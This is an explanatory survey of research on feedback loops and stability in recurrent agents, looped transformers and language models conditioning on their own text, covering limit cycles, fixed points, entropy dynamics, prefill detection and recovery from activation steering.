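Studying a network's internal loop alone can miss behaviour that arises from its interaction with the environment. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the network and its environment as one system in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. The system's joint state is (*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *s*ₜ describes the environment and *h*ₜ is the network's hidden state.

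The agents trained on mazes, of which they could see only a small part, and on arcade-style games from a collection called Procgen. They were plain recurrent networks, gated networks (GRUs) or Mamba models. Some learned through PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients, and others through evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights. Each agent repeated the same level many times. Each time an agent reached the goal of a maze, the program returned it to the start but left its hidden state unchanged.

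After a few attempts, the agent settled on a route, and its hidden state began to follow the same closed path on every attempt. Li and colleagues identify these paths as limit cycles, which are closed paths that attract nearby states. To measure the attraction, they ran two copies of the system from almost identical states and tracked the distance between them. They then averaged the logarithm of the factor by which this distance changed at each step. A value of −0.01 means the distance shrinks by about 1 per cent per step.

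In the three combinations of game, network and training method for which this measure was reported, values clustered below zero for trained networks and were positive for random networks. Recovery was much slower in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games with many moving objects.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about the network on its own. If its input repeats exactly, and every update brings any two hidden states within some region closer together by at least a fixed proportion, the hidden state must converge to a single cycle. For instance, if each update leaves at most 90 per cent of the difference between two states, a cycle of 20 updates leaves at most about 12 per cent. The theorem assumes the repeating input, so it does not prove that the loop through the environment is stable.

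A network fed recorded observations could settle into a cycle whose actions would never have produced those observations. To check for this, Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from a successful route. Most of the cycles produced different actions from those taken on that route. A smaller set produced the same actions, so these cycles could sustain themselves in the game.

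The paper claims more broadly that limit cycles help recurrent agents generalise by suppressing "nuisance variability", meaning irrelevant variation from an uncertain environment. The measurements show only that small differences usually fade, which would also happen in a network where the effect of a single push passively died away. The program, rather than the network, also erases errors in the agent's position by returning it to the start whenever it reaches the goal. The measure treats all differences alike, so it can't show that the system suppresses irrelevant variation while keeping useful information.

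A separate intervention does show that the hidden state guides the route. Agents in the mazes normally needed about 250 steps to explore and settle. The researchers gave some agents a hidden state from an established cycle, keeping only the directions most strongly related to the shape of the route and randomising the rest. These agents settled in about 50 steps. When the researchers instead randomised only those directions, the advantage disappeared.

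### Learning to stop a moving mass

Passive forgetting can't explain success in the task used by Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*. A network pushes a mass along a line and has to bring it to rest at zero. If *x* is the position, *v* the velocity and *u* the network's push, the mass moves according to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ + *u*ₜ.

A moving mass keeps moving unless something pushes it, so only the network can stop it. The network receives the mass's position but not its velocity. Each push affects the positions the network receives later, so the feedback loop runs through the environment.

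Ger and Barak trained two identical networks of 100 units. One learned by controlling the mass, and the other learned to copy a trained controller's responses to random inputs. Both eventually controlled the mass, but halfway through training the copying network became much worse at the task, and its copying error barely reflected the decline.

The network that learned by controlling the mass went through three stages. In the first, it pushed the mass back toward zero in proportion to its current position, with *u* = −*kx*. The eigenvalues of the joint system of network and mass are then 1 ± *i*√*k*. Their absolute value is √(1 + *k*), which is above 1 for any positive *k*, so the mass swings back and forth in growing swings. With *k* = 0.1, the swings grow by about 5 per cent per step.

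Responding to velocity as well can stabilise the system. With *u* = −0.1*x* − 0.5*v*, the eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.77, so the swings shrink by about 23 per cent per step. But the network has to infer the velocity from successive positions, which requires memory. In the second stage, its recurrent weights developed this ability while its performance barely improved. The stage ended when the joint system became stable. In the third, the network learned to bring the mass to zero quickly and without oscillation.

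In their analysis of the first stage, Ger and Barak set the recurrent weights to zero. The network then has no internal loop, but the joint system of network and environment still oscillates. Someone who examined only the recurrent weights would miss this loop through the environment, so Ger and Barak calculate eigenvalues for the joint system.

Their mathematical results cover linear networks with simple recurrent connectivity. For these networks, they derive the joint system exactly, along with its eigenvalues in the first stage when the recurrent weights are zero. Their account of the second stage relies on approximations and on a training objective they constructed to balance immediate control against long-term stability. The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations, including a second task in which a network learned to track a moving target's slower movements before its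 faster ones.

The simulations are also fairly direct evidence of regulation, because the mass returned to zero from random starting positions and velocities. The researchers chose the controlled variable and the setpoint when they designed the task, so the network learned only how to regulate. Training did not include a sustained push, so the network had no need to learn integral control. With the example gains above, a constant extra push of 0.01 would leave the mass at 0.1 instead of zero.

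### Hidden states as value gradients

The network in this task needed to estimate velocity, and researchers often assume that a recurrent agent's hidden state estimates whatever the agent cannot observe. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose more specifically that it represents the gradient of the value function. The value function gives the lowest total future cost that an agent can achieve from each state, and its gradient, which corresponds to the co-state in optimal control, describes how much this cost would change if the state changed slightly. Leeftink and colleagues argue that an agent's memory needs to hold only this gradient, because the best action depends on it.

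A certain class of recurrent network can provably represent the gradient exactly and choose optimal actions if it observes the full state without noise, starts with the correct hidden state, and has weights that match the environment. The proof does not show that training will produce such a network. There is also an exact version for partly observed linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

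In that linear case, the gradient is a fixed linear function of the state, so a network that only estimated the state would also appear to represent the gradient. To separate the two representations, Leeftink and colleagues used a nonlinear system, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, which oscillates if left alone. The networks observed a noisy or partial signal of the cell's voltage and had to bring the system to rest. This task again involves a loop through the environment.

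The researchers tested how well a linear model could predict the optimal gradient from each network's hidden state. For comparison, they predicted the gradient from the true state, which explained about 87 per cent of the variation along optimal trajectories. They trained a second set of networks with an extra objective of matching their hidden states to an estimate of the gradient. The table gives the average difference in the share of variation explained, relative to the prediction from the true state.

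| Network type | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 | +0.049 | +0.060 |

Only S6 clearly exceeded the baseline with reward alone, but every type except LRU did with the extra objective. The GRU and LSTM improved most even though the proof doesn't cover them, so the training objective seems to matter more than the architecture.

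The objective also improved the average performance of the three network types tested on two simulated humanoid robots, although S6 gained little. This suggests that the gradient is a useful training signal. It is weaker evidence that ordinary agents use the gradient, since most networks trained on reward alone represented it no better than an estimate of the state would. Even where a linear model can read the gradient, only an intervention could show that the agent's actions depend on it. Although the tasks require regulation, the study measured how well the networks encoded the gradient and how much reward they received, not how they responded to a sustained disturbance.

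## What happens when a transformer's layers are run in a loop?

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times for each token, carrying its state from one pass to the next as a recurrent agent carries its hidden state from one observation to the next. Researchers can therefore look for its fixed points much as they do in recurrent networks.

A looped language model has up to three parts. The opening layers run once and turn the text into vectors, the middle block runs several times, and the closing layers run once and prepare the final state for the prediction. A 4-layer block run 32 times does as much computation as 128 layers, with the weights of only 4.

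Many designs also supply the original input again at every pass, which is called input injection. A loop with a single number shows why this helps. Let *x* be the state and *e* the input, with the update *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *e*. If *e* is 1, a start at 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, a start at 10 gives 6, 4 and 3, and both approach 2. If *e* is 3, every start leads to 6. This limit, called the fixed point, depends on the input but not on the starting state. Without the injected *e*, the state would shrink to zero whatever the prompt, so a loop without injection has to preserve some trace of its starting state for its result to depend on the prompt. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves a local version of the result for stable loops with injection: a small change in the starting state does not move the fixed point, but a change in the input does.

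Most looped models repeat the whole block in order, so three layers run as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, instead repeat each layer before moving on, as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their larger, 20-billion-parameter model runs each layer only twice, so its activations have little chance to settle to a fixed point. The evidence on fixed points comes from smaller models that repeat the whole block.

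### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four open models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They ran each block for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far earlier states were from it. The distance always reaches zero at the last state, so it is evidence of convergence only if it falls early. It fell within a few passes in three of the models, but in the fourth, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

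| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Input injection | Typical passes in training | Approaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | no | 4 | no |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | yes | 32 | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | yes | 32 | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | yes | 8 | yes |

(Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model that researchers converted into a looped one.)

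At a fixed point of the block, the individual layers still change the state. Suppose a block has two layers, one that adds 3 and one that halves the result. Its fixed point is 3, but within each pass the state goes from 3 to 6 and back to 3. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole block has a fixed point, the state after each layer has one too. These points usually differ, so once the state settles, it cycles through the same values on every pass.

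A layer's attention pattern depends on the state it receives, so it settles too. Blayney and colleagues prove that the pattern changes between passes by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Over eight passes, each layer's measured attention was most similar to its own attention on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, whose attention changed noticeably only later.

In each pass through the loop, the layers tend to repeat the stages an ordinary transformer goes through once. Attention mixes information across the text in a characteristic pattern, the middle layers hold the representations most useful for answering questions, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. Huginn was a partial exception because its mixing pattern matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of.

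About 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens across the GSM8K test set never reached a fixed point, and instead oscillated or drifted steadily. A long opening instruction that described a persona raised this to 0.14 per cent. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser test to eight models. It counted a token as settled if the state's last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. In the three models with input injection, 98 to 100 per cent of tokens settled. In the base versions of Ouro, the figure was 10 to 19 per cent with 1.4 billion parameters and 93 to 96 per cent with 2.6 billion. LoopUS, which has no injection but smooths the state between passes, also settled. A loop can therefore settle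 without injection, at least over the 6 to 20 passes these models ran.

### Why injection makes settling easier

To explain the effect of injection, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Be* + *R*(*x*, *e*),

where the matrix *A* carries over the old state, *B* brings in the input, and *R* contains everything nonlinear, including attention. If *R* is left out, each pass multiplies a departure from the fixed point by *A*, and the departure dies away only if the spectral radius of *A* is below 1. Without injection, the block adds its output to an unchanged copy of the state, so *A* is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. The linear part then preserves every departure for ever.

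With injection, a learned matrix combines the state and the input before each pass, and *A* is the part of that matrix that acts on the state. In a wide network, the usual random initialisation gives *A* a spectral radius below 1, and it can stay below 1 after training. The measured spectral radius was 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 in Huginn.

The argument covers only the retrofitted models and Parcae. Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream, so the equation does not describe them, and Huginn's 0.24 does little to explain why it settles. Even in the other models, the omitted part, *R*, can reverse the conclusion. In one dimension, each loop multiplies a departure by the slope of the linear part plus the slope of *R*. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.7 add up to 1.2, which is unstable, while slopes of 1 and −0.4 add up to 0.6, which is stable.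 A small spectral radius for *A* therefore makes settling easier but does not guarantee it.

Experiments on untrained networks give more direct evidence. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, using the normalisation arrangements from Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, and tested each with and without injection. Injection stabilised every arrangement except Ouro's, and none was stable without it. For the retrofitted models' arrangement, they also calculated the Jacobian of the whole block, including the nonlinear part, and found that injection moved its eigenvalues into the stable range.

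Random networks also settle into fixed points, so a fixed point in a trained model is weak evidence that training built a mechanism to hold the state there.

In one of the unstable arrangements, the state kept growing, so its direction hardly changed between passes and the arrangement looked stable at first. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns the state by about 0.6 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for a state of length 1. If a study reports only the similarity of directions, unlimited growth could look like convergence.

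### More passes than in training

If a loop has settled, extra passes should do no harm. Blayney and colleagues found that the layers of retrofitted Llama kept behaving the same way well beyond the number of passes used in training, while Ouro's layers gradually changed their behaviour. Earlier results they cite also show that Ouro performs worse with extra passes, while Huginn stays level or improves.

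These models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix *A*. They trained each model with a random number of passes, averaging 8 and at most 16, then ran it for up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the model's predictions got worse beyond the training range, and its attention drifted. With ρ = 0.25, all three stayed steady. This is the paper's best evidence that stability itself matters, because little else differed between the models.

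Later passes through the loop can add little to a model's predictions or make them worse. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each pass predicted the next token of a prompt. Huginn, run for 16 passes, made 95 per cent of its gain by the eighth to tenth. Ouro 1.4B, which was trained with four passes, reached a peak accuracy of 0.605 but dropped to 0.580 after six.

### LayerNorm as gain control

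LayerNorm, which rescales a vector before a layer processes it, affects stability in another way. Buehlmaier (2026) studied a small loop based on Parcae in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, first circulated as *LayerNorm as implicit gain control in looped transformers*. On each pass, the state keeps a fraction ρ of its old value, called the carry, and the block adds an update.

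LayerNorm cancels overall scale, so a change of fixed size affects its output less when the state is larger. Doubling the spread of a vector's entries halves LayerNorm's sensitivity to a small change. The size of the state depends on the carry, ρ. If the block adds an update of size *F* on each pass, the state settles at size *F*/(1 − ρ). With *F* = 1, that is 2 for a carry of 0.5 and 10 for a carry of 0.9. A stronger carry therefore reduces the block's gain by enlarging the state.

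Buehlmaier checked the relationship by shrinking the input to LayerNorm to as little as 0.003 times its original size. The block's sensitivity ranged from 0.24 to 981, but multiplying it by the smallest spread of any token's vector always gave a value between 2.2 and 4.2.

Even with the lower gain, a push could grow for a while before it faded. When all entries of the state had the same carry, the loop's Jacobian had a largest singular value above 1 and a spectral radius below 1 at every fixed point that Buehlmaier verified. Hannagan found the same combination in the Continuous Thought Machine. When the loop started from an artificially small state, some pushes grew as much as 147-fold over eight passes, but every disturbed state that Buehlmaier tested returned to its original fixed point. A minority of random networks had not settled after 20,000 passes and may have had no fixed point to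 return to.

"Gain control" here refers to the block's sensitivity. LayerNorm makes the update nearly independent of the state's size, rather than measuring that size and pushing it back towards a target. Any excess in size fades because the carry keeps only a fraction of it.

A stable fixed point also doesn't always hold the answer. Buehlmaier trained one small model on a copying task that required several passes. Training made the model's fixed point more stable, but the model answered correctly only when the number of passes was close to the number used in training. With more passes, its state settled and the correct answers were lost. The trained models had vectors of at most 32 numbers, so these results may not apply to large models.

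### Does normalisation keep extra passes usable?

Ouro normalises its state between passes as well as inside the block. This extra step may keep its later passes usable by stopping the state from growing until the model fails. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, argue instead that whether later passes remain usable depends on whether a model runs with the same loop it trained with.

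They first removed the step from the released Ouro models but kept the final normalisation before the output. On a task with two possible answers, the unmodified 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.642 after four passes and still scored 0.583 after 32. The altered model scored 0.058 after three passes and zero from the fourth onwards. Guessing would have scored 0.5, so the model had stopped giving either of the permitted answers. The length of its state never grew to much more than twice what it was after the first pass, so runaway growth is an unlikely cause.

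That result alone could mean that normalisation is essential. The researchers therefore trained small models from scratch, 16 with the step and 16 without it, always using four passes. The average accuracies on the same kind of task were:

| Passes when tested | Trained with normalisation between passes | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
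| 8 | 0.772 | 0.997 |
| 16 | 0.618 | 0.981 |
| 32 | 0.584 | 0.932 |

The step that Ouro needed made these models worse at every depth. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a model's final stages learn to read the states its own loop produces, and that any change to the loop breaks this match. A repair experiment supports this. When they removed the step from small models trained with it, retraining only the output stage recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, while also retraining the block's last layer recovered all of it.

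Agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the small models with normalisation also ran the loop they had trained with and still deteriorated beyond four passes. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that letting the state grow helps. In the models without normalisation, the state grew almost fivefold, so each update may have changed it by a smaller proportion, much as in Buehlmaier's account of gain. Normalising between passes would prevent this shrinkage. The team did not measure the updates, so this is a conjecture. A second task showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference beyond four passes. The models had only 19 million parameters and solved artificial problems, so it is unclear whether a large language model would also do better without normalisation.

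A looped model's state can also keep growing with almost no effect on the output. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model with 30 million parameters to answer multi-step questions about invented facts. In the pass that first produced the right answer, the normalised state turned by about 53 degrees. By the eighth iteration it turned by only about 1 degree, while the state's length kept increasing. The final LayerNorm removes differences in length, so this growth had almost no effect on the prediction, which had already settled. The evidence comes from one set of invented facts and two training runs with the same random seed.

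### Following a path, one pass at a time

Some loops are useful because their state keeps changing. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a permutation that links 16 numbered nodes into a single cycle. The model receives the links in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops, and must output the node those hops lead to. Every intermediate node is known, so the researchers could check how far along the path the model had got after each layer.

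A four-layer block applied eight times in a loop learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, trained with the same settings and eight times the parameters, never learned it. At a lower learning rate, the 32-layer transformer succeeded in four of five runs, so ordinary layers can do the task but are harder to train.

The looped models and the ordinary transformer solved multi-hop questions differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each intermediate node from the internal state. On an eight-hop question with 16 passes available, two of the three looped models examined advanced by about one node per pass and finished by the twelfth. With only four passes, the models covered several nodes in each. In the ordinary transformer, on a four-hop question, the nodes after the start mostly became readable only in the last seven layers.

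The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. They ran the eight-pass model on two prompts with the same links but different starting nodes. After a chosen pass, they copied the state at the answer position from one run into the other, then ran the remaining passes. In two of three models, copying the state after the second pass or later always produced the answer to the prompt it came from. In the third, this was true only from the sixth pass on.

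The stored position therefore guides the rest of the path, but it may be tied to the particular set of links. When the two prompts had different links, the model continued from the copied node along the links in its own prompt in only one of five training runs. These models had no input injection and at most about 26 million parameters, and Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that ordinary language training would produce the same mechanism.

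### Does a settled loop regulate anything?

As with passive decay, a loop that settles after a single push may still fail to oppose a push that continues. The spectral radius does not reveal whether it does, because it ignores the sign of the feedback. Consider two one-number loops:

| Loop gain per pass | Spectral radius | Effect of a single push of 1, after many passes | Effect of a push of 1 at every pass |
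|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

If the return path were cut, the repeated push would produce an effect of 1. The first loop doubles that effect and the second reduces it by a third, but both settle equally fast. The spectral radii measured in looped models are compatible with either kind of loop.

Olszowiec and colleagues ran the closest thing to a disturbance test on full-sized looped models. They added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt. In models with input injection, noise 50 times as large as the state left the shares of fluent and broken answers about the same. Models without injection produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state.

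The contrast mostly reflects where each design keeps the prompt. The models with injection start from random numbers anyway and receive an undamaged copy of the prompt at every pass. In the others, the starting state holds the only copy, so the noise destroys the prompt. The recovery was also incomplete. At the highest noise level, the average overlap in wording with the undisturbed answers was between 0.39 and 0.77, where 1 means identical. These models always chose the most likely token, so an exact return to the same states would have reproduced the same words. But a small remaining difference could have changed one token and, through it, the rest of the text.

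This noise and Buehlmaier's pushes were both single disturbances, which passive decay can also erase. The copying experiment by Sesodia and colleagues changed a variable with a known meaning, the current node, and in most cases the loop did not oppose the change. The model continued from the new node, even though the original starting node was still in the prompt, where attention could have reached it. The current node therefore behaved more like the running total in a sentiment network than the temperature in a heated room.

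None of these studies identified a controlled variable and its setpoint, or applied a push at every pass and then cut the return path. This experiment would be fairly simple in a model with input injection. A researcher could add the same small vector to the state after every pass, leave the injected input unchanged, and measure how far the settled state moves. To cut the return path, the researcher could repeat the test while feeding the block the states recorded in an undisturbed run, so that the vector's effect could not build up or cancel over passes. Any direction in which the state moved less with the loop intact than with it cut would be a candidate for a controlled variable. Its setpoint would probably differ between prompts, because the fixed point depends on the input.

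## Does a language model regulate itself through the text it writes?

An ordinary language model has no repeated block of layers, but it still forms a loop by reading the text it writes. Researchers have studied two quantities that this loop might regulate: the model's confidence about the next token, and how well its text stays on the question when something pushes it off topic.

### Confidence on a model's own text

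The surprise of a token is *S* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Entropy, *H*, is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability.

A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model is trained further to act as an assistant. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that instruct models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages.

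Those two figures differ in the type of text, chat or web pages, as well as in whether the model wrote it. In a better-controlled test, five instruct models answered the same 20 questions, and each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't be due to one model writing more predictable text than the rest. But the gap was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters, and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama had no lower entropy on the instruct version's answers than on the other models' answers.

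In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers then extended it to text in other formats. Neither stage trains a model on the text it is currently writing, so a model can acquire the effect without being trained in this loop.

### The effect of one token

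Low entropy on a model's own text doesn't by itself establish feedback. For that, a token the model has written must change its later confidence. G. and Lindsey tested this by holding a context fixed and changing only the token after it:

1. Compute the model's distribution over the next token, and its entropy *H*.
2. Append one token from a chosen rank in that distribution, and record its surprise *S*.
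3. Compute the entropy *H*′ of the model's next distribution.
4. Repeat for 20 ranks.

They did this in 20 chat contexts with the instruct model, and in 50 web-text contexts with both the instruct model and the base model. The results roughly followed a straight line:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β,

where Δ*H* = *H*′ − *H*. The number *a* is the model's sensitivity to a token that is more or less surprising than expected, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. Sensitivity was similar in all three conditions. β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token of ordinary surprise.

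### What happens at different temperatures

In normal generation, a sampler picks each token using the model's own probabilities, which a setting called temperature can adjust. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the more likely tokens, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more probable.

At temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy by definition, so the first term of the equation averages to zero and any steady drift comes from β. At lower temperatures, the average surprise is less than the entropy, so entropy drops. The next tokens are then even less surprising, which makes the model still more confident.

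To put numbers on this, suppose that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and take *a* = 0.2 and β = 0 for illustration. The entropy is 0.50 nats, and one step has these average effects:

| Temperature | Chance of sampling the likelier token | Average surprise, in nats | Predicted change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.30 | −8% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
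| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | +7% |

(Surprise and entropy here refer to the model's probabilities before the temperature changes them.)

In G. and Lindsey's measurements of the base model, entropy changed in the predicted directions. Across 20 continuations at each temperature, it stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. This modestly supports the equation, but the fall at lower temperatures could have another cause. Text sampled at a low temperature tends to repeat itself, and a model can predict repeated text by copying it, without a general response to surprise.

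Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy often fell during generation in both base and instruct models, even at temperature 1. They measured it as a branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step, calculated as e^*H* with *H* averaged over tokens. Instruct training lowered this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. They attribute the decline during generation largely to the model conditioning on its own output, based on an experiment that substituted different opening text. Unexpected text could temporarily reverse the decline.

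Their sampling method may explain part of the difference from the flat curve. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, which removes the most surprising ones. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, dropping the last lowers the average surprise from 0.90 to 0.74 nats. By the equation above, entropy should then drift down. The two studies also used different prompts, and Yang and colleagues calculated entropy after removing the unlikely tokens, so the two curves are not directly comparable.

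Applying the chat value of β at every token would give wrong predictions for a whole answer. If β were −0.3 throughout, entropy would fall below 3 per cent of its initial value within ten tokens, but real answers keep reaching points where several words would fit. G. and Lindsey measured the chat value at the start of the reply, where the first word often determines how the sentence will go. The web contexts had no such starting point, so part of the difference in β may come from position rather than chat format.

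### Does this loop regulate confidence?

The equation can be rearranged to separate the part of the effect that travels through the sampled token:

*H*′ ≈ (1 − *a* + β)*H* + *aS*.

When entropy is higher, the sampled tokens are more surprising on average, and more surprising tokens raise the entropy of the next prediction. Both effects have the same sign, so this is positive feedback.

With *a* = 0.2 and β = 0, a small departure in entropy would shrink to 0.8 of its size at each token if surprise stayed at its undisturbed value. With the loop closed, the factor in the two-token example is 0.92 at temperature 0.5 and 1 at temperature 1, so the return path through the text makes departures last longer. A push of 0.01 nats at every token would build up to 0.05 nats with the path cut. With the path intact, it would build up to about 0.13 nats at temperature 0.5 and grow without limit at temperature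 1.

At temperature 0.5, the loop in this example more than doubles the effect of a sustained push on entropy, whereas a control loop would reduce it. The loop is therefore not controlling entropy, even though entropy falls towards zero from any starting value, as it would under control with a setpoint of zero. These figures come from a fitted line and invented values, and nobody has pushed entropy throughout a generated text and compared the results with the return path intact and cut. The feedback would still be positive with other values, as long as *a* is positive and models produce more surprising tokens when they are uncertain.

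This kind of response makes sense as prediction. An unexpected word is evidence that the text is harder to predict than it seemed, so the model should spread its probability over more words, whereas a regulator of confidence would have to concentrate it on fewer.

Surprise can also decline without a feedback loop. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama answer a question in the voices of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and then read each answer under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, surprise was two to three times as high as under the prompt that had produced the answer, and the gap narrowed as the model read on. The text was already fixed, so the model's predictions could not influence it, and the model was only adapting to what it read.

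### Steering the surprise signal

The token swap changes the text, so it can't show which internal signal carries the effect. G. and Lindsey therefore grouped the model's internal states by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged the states in each group. They then steered the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards one of these averages. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The change in entropy was roughly as large as the change in surprise that the steering imitated.

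The model also has a readable representation of its own entropy, but steering along it over a range of 0.93 nats moved output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The two experiments used different layers and steering strengths, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a researcher who looked for a confidence controller by decoding entropy would probably have chosen the wrong signal.

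G. and Lindsey list how the surprise signal changes entropy, and what else contributes to the effect, as open questions. Neurons that adjust confidence within a single pass are one place to look. Until someone finds the connection between the signal and entropy, researchers can't cut it inside the model while leaving the text and everything else unchanged.

### Noticing inserted text

If a model can detect changes to its text, it might correct them. G. and Lindsey tested this with prefills, words that an experimenter places at the start of a model's answer. For example, they asked the model to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". The instruct model had usually settled on a topic before its first word, and a prefill about another topic raised its entropy over the next few hundred tokens in all eight subject areas tested. In the base model, such prefills lowered entropy, perhaps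 because the topic was still open and the prefill narrowed it.

The instruct model could also report a prefill when instructed to check for one. To find out how, the researchers took the vectors the model had stored for "think of a food", which later positions access through attention, and replaced them with those for a question about haggis. The prefill then matched the stored question, and the model stopped reporting it. Across five subject areas, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the others.

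When the model had chosen its own topic, the same replacement created a mismatch and made the model report a prefill that wasn't there. This happened in all eight areas for at least one timing of the replacement. The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the question and answer only when it is about to give its verdict, which is too late to guide the answer.

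This verdict does not depend on the surprise signal. The researchers split the effect of the replacement into a part along the model's representations of entropy and surprise and a part orthogonal to them. The orthogonal part reproduced the whole effect on the verdict, while the other part left it unchanged. So the rise in entropy after a prefill and the explicit report of it depend on different pathways in the model, at least in Llama-3.1-70B and on these prompts.

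Other explicit judgements may work differently. G. asked the same model whether it had written a short summary. Without steering, the model's average probability of claiming authorship was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Strong steering along an entropy direction raised the probability to about 0.99 for both or lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary.

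Low entropy alone does not make the model classify a text as its own, though, because it classified famous passages as written by someone else when it read them with very low entropy. G. could not identify the circuit behind these judgements.

A model can also undo an alteration without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after a prefill argued for the opposite one, without identifying the prefill as foreign. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the prefill, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they returned to their usual preference.

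### Recovering from a steered answer

Continuously steering a model towards a topic is a stronger test, because the effect won't simply fade. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday tasks, such as calculating a probability or organising a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated subject.

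The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into a large set of components, called latents, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers added one latent's direction to the residual stream at one layer for every generated token. They set the strength for each latent so that the model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

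Sometimes the model stopped partway through a response and started again. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response at explicit restarts and scored the attempts separately, so recoveries without an explicit restart did not count.

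With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and did better than its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The other four models were below 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 trials without steering contained a restart. Steering vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on steering with sparse autoencoders.

These figures are good evidence that steering causes restarts but weaker evidence that restarts help. About half of the restarts led to a higher score, which is what we would expect, ties aside, if second attempts were no better than first attempts on average.

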